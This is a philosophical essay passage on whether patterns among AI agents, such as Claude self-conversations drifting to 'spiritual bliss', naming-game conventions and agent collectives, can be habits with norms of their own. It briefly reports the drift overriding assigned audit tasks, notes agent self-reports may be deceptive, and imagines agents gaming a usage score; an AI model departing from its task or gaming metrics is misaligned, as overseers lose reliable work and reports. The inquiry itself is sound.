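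A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so conversations don't change the model itself. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that when one user tells a model a fact, the next user won't benefit from it. An exchange between models can therefore change only the *context*, which is the text a model processes during that conversation, and any memory the agents keep outside the model, such as shared files.

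With that restriction in mind, we can put four questions to any pattern among AI agents.

1. Does it fade if the agents stop repeating it?
2. Does repeating it strengthen whatever produces it?
3. Do several such patterns depend on one another?
4. Does the group act to protect them when they are in danger?

The first two questions come from Egbert and Barandiaran's account of a habit. The other two reflect Barandiaran and Rama's view that a single habit is not yet a subject, and they also help exclude river channels.

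De Jaegher and Di Paolo define social interaction as requiring at least two autonomous agents who remain autonomous throughout. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right that ChatGPT isn't autonomous, an exchange between two language models can't be a social interaction in this sense. The exchange could still be an autonomous pattern, because a system can be autonomous even if none of its parts is, as a cell is autonomous although its molecules aren't.

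### Conversations between two copies of Claude

The best-known self-reinforcing exchange between language models is described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks that its developer, Anthropic, published in May 2025. Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of the model and let them talk about whatever they liked for 30 turns, and repeated this 200 times. The conversations tended to turn to consciousness and then to spiritual themes. Late in one, the copies were exchanging rows of spiral symbols and short lines about gratitude and eternity. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had emerged without intentional training.

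In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations took the same course, from consciousness and philosophy to gratitude and then to something like bliss. The symbol counts in the system card suggest that the conversations varied much more in how far they went. They averaged 15 spiral symbols each, about 3,000 in total, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them.

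Claude also reached the blissful state in some of Anthropic's automated tests, in which an auditor gave it a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13 percent of these interactions, including one that began with plans for a criminal network and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

Later models seem to drift toward other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on a range of Claude models, lists the most common topic in 200 conversations for each model. Consciousness was the most common for Claude Opus 4 (about 35 percent of conversations) and Sonnet 4 (about 72 percent). For Opus 4.6 it was performativity (about 46 percent), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about half). These figures don't show how many conversations became blissful, because a conversation about consciousness can stay dry. But they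 suggest that where the conversations end up depends on how Anthropic trained each model, and isn't where any two language models would arrive if they talked for long enough.

Of the criteria for a habit, the drift best meets the one that repetition should strengthen it. A model continues the text in its context, so one grateful message makes another likely, and after twenty of them there is little else to respond to. But this strengthening ends with the conversation, and the next pair of copies starts again from a greeting.

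The drift doesn't fade with disuse either. If nobody connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 for a year, the next pair would presumably drift just as the first did, because the tendency lies in the weights, which conversations don't change. For the same reason, repeating the exchange doesn't strengthen the tendency. Repetition could have a lasting effect if Anthropic trained a new model on the old conversations, but then the company would be deciding whether the pattern continued.

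It is also unclear whether the pattern needs two participants. Researchers could test this with an equivalent of the mobile lure, replacing one copy with messages recorded from an earlier conversation. The other copy would then receive equally blissful text from something that couldn't respond to it. If the live copy drifted just as far, the interaction would contribute very little to the pattern, which would come mostly from how the model continues text. Until somebody tries this, the case for a self-sustaining interaction is weaker for Claude than for the people in the touch experiment.

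The copies also did little to keep their conversations going. Anthropic reports in the same system card that when Claude was left to decide for itself, it ended conversations with itself at turn 7 on average. The 30-turn conversations therefore probably lasted that long because the software kept passing messages back and forth. The walkers in the corridor, by contrast, were trying to leave and couldn't.

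Departing from an assigned norm isn't enough for having a norm of one's own, since a thermostat with a loose wire also stops following its setting. In the audits, the drift overrode the task, much as smoking can override a host's duties to his guests, but that by itself doesn't show that the agents had norms of their own.

### Conventions in groups of language models

A convention such as a shared word differs between conversations because their histories differ, so it is less likely than the spiritual drift to be in the weights already. Researchers study conventions with the *naming game*. Members of a group meet in changing pairs, each proposes a name for something, and the two score if their names match. Each player remembers some past games and uses them to guess what the next partner will say. No player sees the whole group or has a reason to care whether it agrees, but groups of people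 often settle on a single name.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Ashery and colleagues had groups of language models play the naming game. They also tested how many committed members, who always use a rival name, it takes to overturn an established convention. Theoretical models put this critical mass between 10 and 40 percent of a group, and Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people that support about 25 percent. Outside the laboratory, estimates range from 0.3 percent for some linguistic changes to 30 or 40 percent for gender conventions in company leadership.

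*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with the human results. In one run, all 24 agents shared a convention until six of them became committed to a rival. After another 162 two-agent games, an average of 13.5 per agent, the rival had completely replaced it. The study could estimate a critical mass for only seven of the twelve models, and none fell in the human range of 21 to 25 percent. Groups of language models can hold and lose conventions, but how firmly they hold them seems to vary with the model, and results from groups of people don't predict it well.

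Such a convention comes closer to a habit than the Claude conversations do. Suppose each agent remembers its last five games. Each time two agents use the shared name, that game replaces the oldest one in both their memories. If an agent met the rival name five times in a row, it would forget the old one. So the convention lasts because agents keep using it, and each use renews the memories that lead them to use it again. This strengthening soon reaches a limit, though, because an agent can remember at most five successes.

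Time alone doesn't weaken the convention. If the agents stop playing for a year, their memories stay the same, and they resume with the same name. As with the simulated robot, the pattern is at risk when activity continues and something else can replace it.

The weights may also act as a hidden backup. If researchers emptied all the memories several times and the group settled on the same name again every time, the name would have persisted because of a bias in the model toward it, just as process B kept running because of the backup generator in the first section's diagram. Different names in different runs would instead show that the group's own history had been keeping the name in use.

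The convention does badly on the last two tests. A single name isn't a network, since no other practice in the game depends on it. Nothing in the game protects it, either. The agents in the benchmark didn't warn one another about the six dissenters or refuse to play with them. Each kept guessing what its next partner would say, and changed its guess after enough mismatches. Once the old name was gone, the agents matched as well as before, so it is hard to say who or what was worse off.

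A pattern of this kind doesn't even require a language model. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulated games with only two names. To save computing time, it didn't call a model at every turn but used probabilities extracted beforehand from four models, which gave the chance of each name for each state of an agent's memory. Populations in the older, purely mathematical naming game also agree, after a median of 2,076 games in the benchmark's comparison. The fastest language models needed about a twenty-eighth as many, or roughly 74. If the convention had a norm of its own, so would a convention among agents that only look up numbers in a table. A defender of the habit view might accept this, as some accept that a glider has norms, but the agents' intelligence wouldn't be part of the reason.

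### Collectives as a medium for artificial life

A naming game leaves out most of what current agents can do. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) propose using richer groups of agents as a medium for artificial life, the field that also includes the glider and Tierra. They describe a single language model as an inert artefact, but the agents in the groups they propose have lasting memories, act without a prompt, talk to one another in a shared environment, and can write tools and skills that other agents pick up and recombine.

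Najarro and colleagues compare the agents to cells in a body. Cells are very complicated, but much about the body depends on how they interact, and we can often ignore what happens inside each one. The comparison helps us decide what to study, but is less useful for deciding whether the group has anything at stake. Most cells die when they leave the body, whereas an agent that leaves its group runs as well as before. If anything in the group is precarious, it must be the practices, not the agents.

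They are careful about what has been achieved so far. They suggest that an individual in such a medium might be spread across weights, memory and tools and might maintain itself by editing its own memory, but they add "if it occurs". They also say that higher-level structures such as norms and coalitions may or may not constrain the agents that form them.

Two of the projects they review are relevant to the tests. On Moltbook, a social platform mainly for AI agents, some posts drew corrections from other agents without anyone coordinating them. This is the closest any of these groups comes to protecting a shared practice, but people often correct one another online, and a model trained on their writing might do the same whether or not a practice was in danger. In TerraLingua, a simulated world with limited resources, agents have finite lifespans. An agent's knowledge outlasts it only if it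 has passed to others or remains in something the agent made, so a practice could outlive all the agents who started it.

However, the usual design of agent memory makes it hard for anything to fade. The agents Najarro and colleagues describe, like those of Masumori and colleagues, keep their identity, routines and memories in text files, so a practice can last without anyone repeating it.

These tests are unusually easy to run in software. Najarro and colleagues point out that researchers can read an agent's memory, change it, and replay events to see what difference the change makes. Researchers can also ask agents why they did something, although Najarro and colleagues warn that the answers may be deceptive or incomplete. Deleting a shared file and seeing which exchanges stop would be better evidence of dependence on the file than the agents' own accounts.

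### An invented example with fading notes

None of these groups clearly passes all four tests, but a hypothetical one might. Suppose ten agents publish a newsletter and keep shared notes on how they do it. Each note loses 1 point a day and gains 5 whenever an agent uses it. The software deletes any note that reaches zero.

A note starts with 10 points and loses one each day, so it disappears after ten days if the agents don't use it. Each use adds 5 points. If the agents use the note every fifth day, it regains what it lost and lasts indefinitely. If they use it every sixth day, it has a net loss of one point per round and is gone after thirty days. The rules build in both fading with disuse and strengthening with use, and a note that does both has the basic features of a habit.

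A note's survival through use isn't enough for a stake, because whatever prompts the agents to use the note might lie outside the group. If a customer asks for a weather table every Monday, the note on weather tables will survive because of the customer's requests, which come from outside the group.

Now suppose the group has three notes that it wrote itself. The first lists sources that have misled the agents before, and they need it to check stories. The second contains abbreviations they have agreed to use when turning checked stories into an issue. The third explains how to sort readers' letters, which arrive only after an issue comes out and which the agents use to decide what to check next. The three tasks therefore form a loop. The agents use the three notes on successive days and repeat this every five days, so each note returns to 10 points after every use.

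If someone deletes the list of sources, checking stops. The agents finish the issue they are working on, sort the letters it brings, and then have nothing left to write or sort. The other two notes are gone within twelve days, although nobody deleted them and all ten agents still work. Here several patterns do depend on one another, and when one fails, the rest end too.

The group's notes also have to hold things that the model couldn't work out again, such as which sources misled this group last spring. A note that says "check names and dates" could vanish without consequence, because any competent language model would check them anyway. The model's training would then be another backup that keeps the practice going. An arbitrary abbreviation is suitable because, as with an arbitrary name in the naming game, the model couldn't work it out again.

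The remaining test is whether the group protects the newsletter. It has a chance to do so because the list of sources, when used every sixth day, declines slowly and still works for thirty days. The situation can therefore get worse before anything fails, as it can for Di Paolo's cell that detects sugar running low. Suppose an agent sees more letters complaining of errors, finds that the others have been skipping the checks, and moves two agents from writing to checking. It has then responded to a danger to the practices, using information that those practices produced.

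There are at least two ways to fake this. An agent might open and close every note each morning, which would keep all the scores high while the newsletter collapsed. To prevent that, the rule would have to count a use only when later work relied on the note. The designer might also have told the agents to keep the newsletter alive no matter what. Their efforts would then follow an assigned norm. We could check by removing the instruction to see whether their behavior changed, as a single sentence about a game changed what GPT-4o did on the simulated grid.

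The designer also chose the numbers but, as with the robot's equation, they don't determine which notes the group writes or which notes come to depend on one another. So on the network version of the habit view, there would be a fairly good case that the practices could do badly by a standard of their own. The case would be stronger if the agents had developed the notes from scratch, without anyone arranging them in a ring, as I did here.

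### What the metabolic view would still find missing

A defender of the metabolic view would first object that the notes disappear only because the designer programmed them to, as with the robot's fading weights. Without that instruction, the notes would last without the group's help.

The collapse of the newsletter also wouldn't damage anything that took part in it. The agents could start a different one the next morning with the same models on the same chips. The newsletter's success doesn't help keep the chips running either. If readers paid for it, the group would have something like OpenLife's budget, but running out of money would still only freeze the group, not damage it.

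A supporter of the habit view can reply that the violinist's quartet could also break up without harming anyone's health, and that something would still have gone badly.

But the players would mind, and defenders of the metabolic view can use this. Perhaps an interaction between people has stakes only because the people in it do. The walkers in the corridor were on their way somewhere, and the quartet was where the violinist saw her friends. An exchange among language models would then have no stakes unless the agents already had some of their own. De Jaegher and Di Paolo's requirement that participants stay autonomous fits this reading, but they give a different reason for it. They say that if one participant lost all autonomy, the other would be dealing with a tool or an object, and the interaction would no longer be social.
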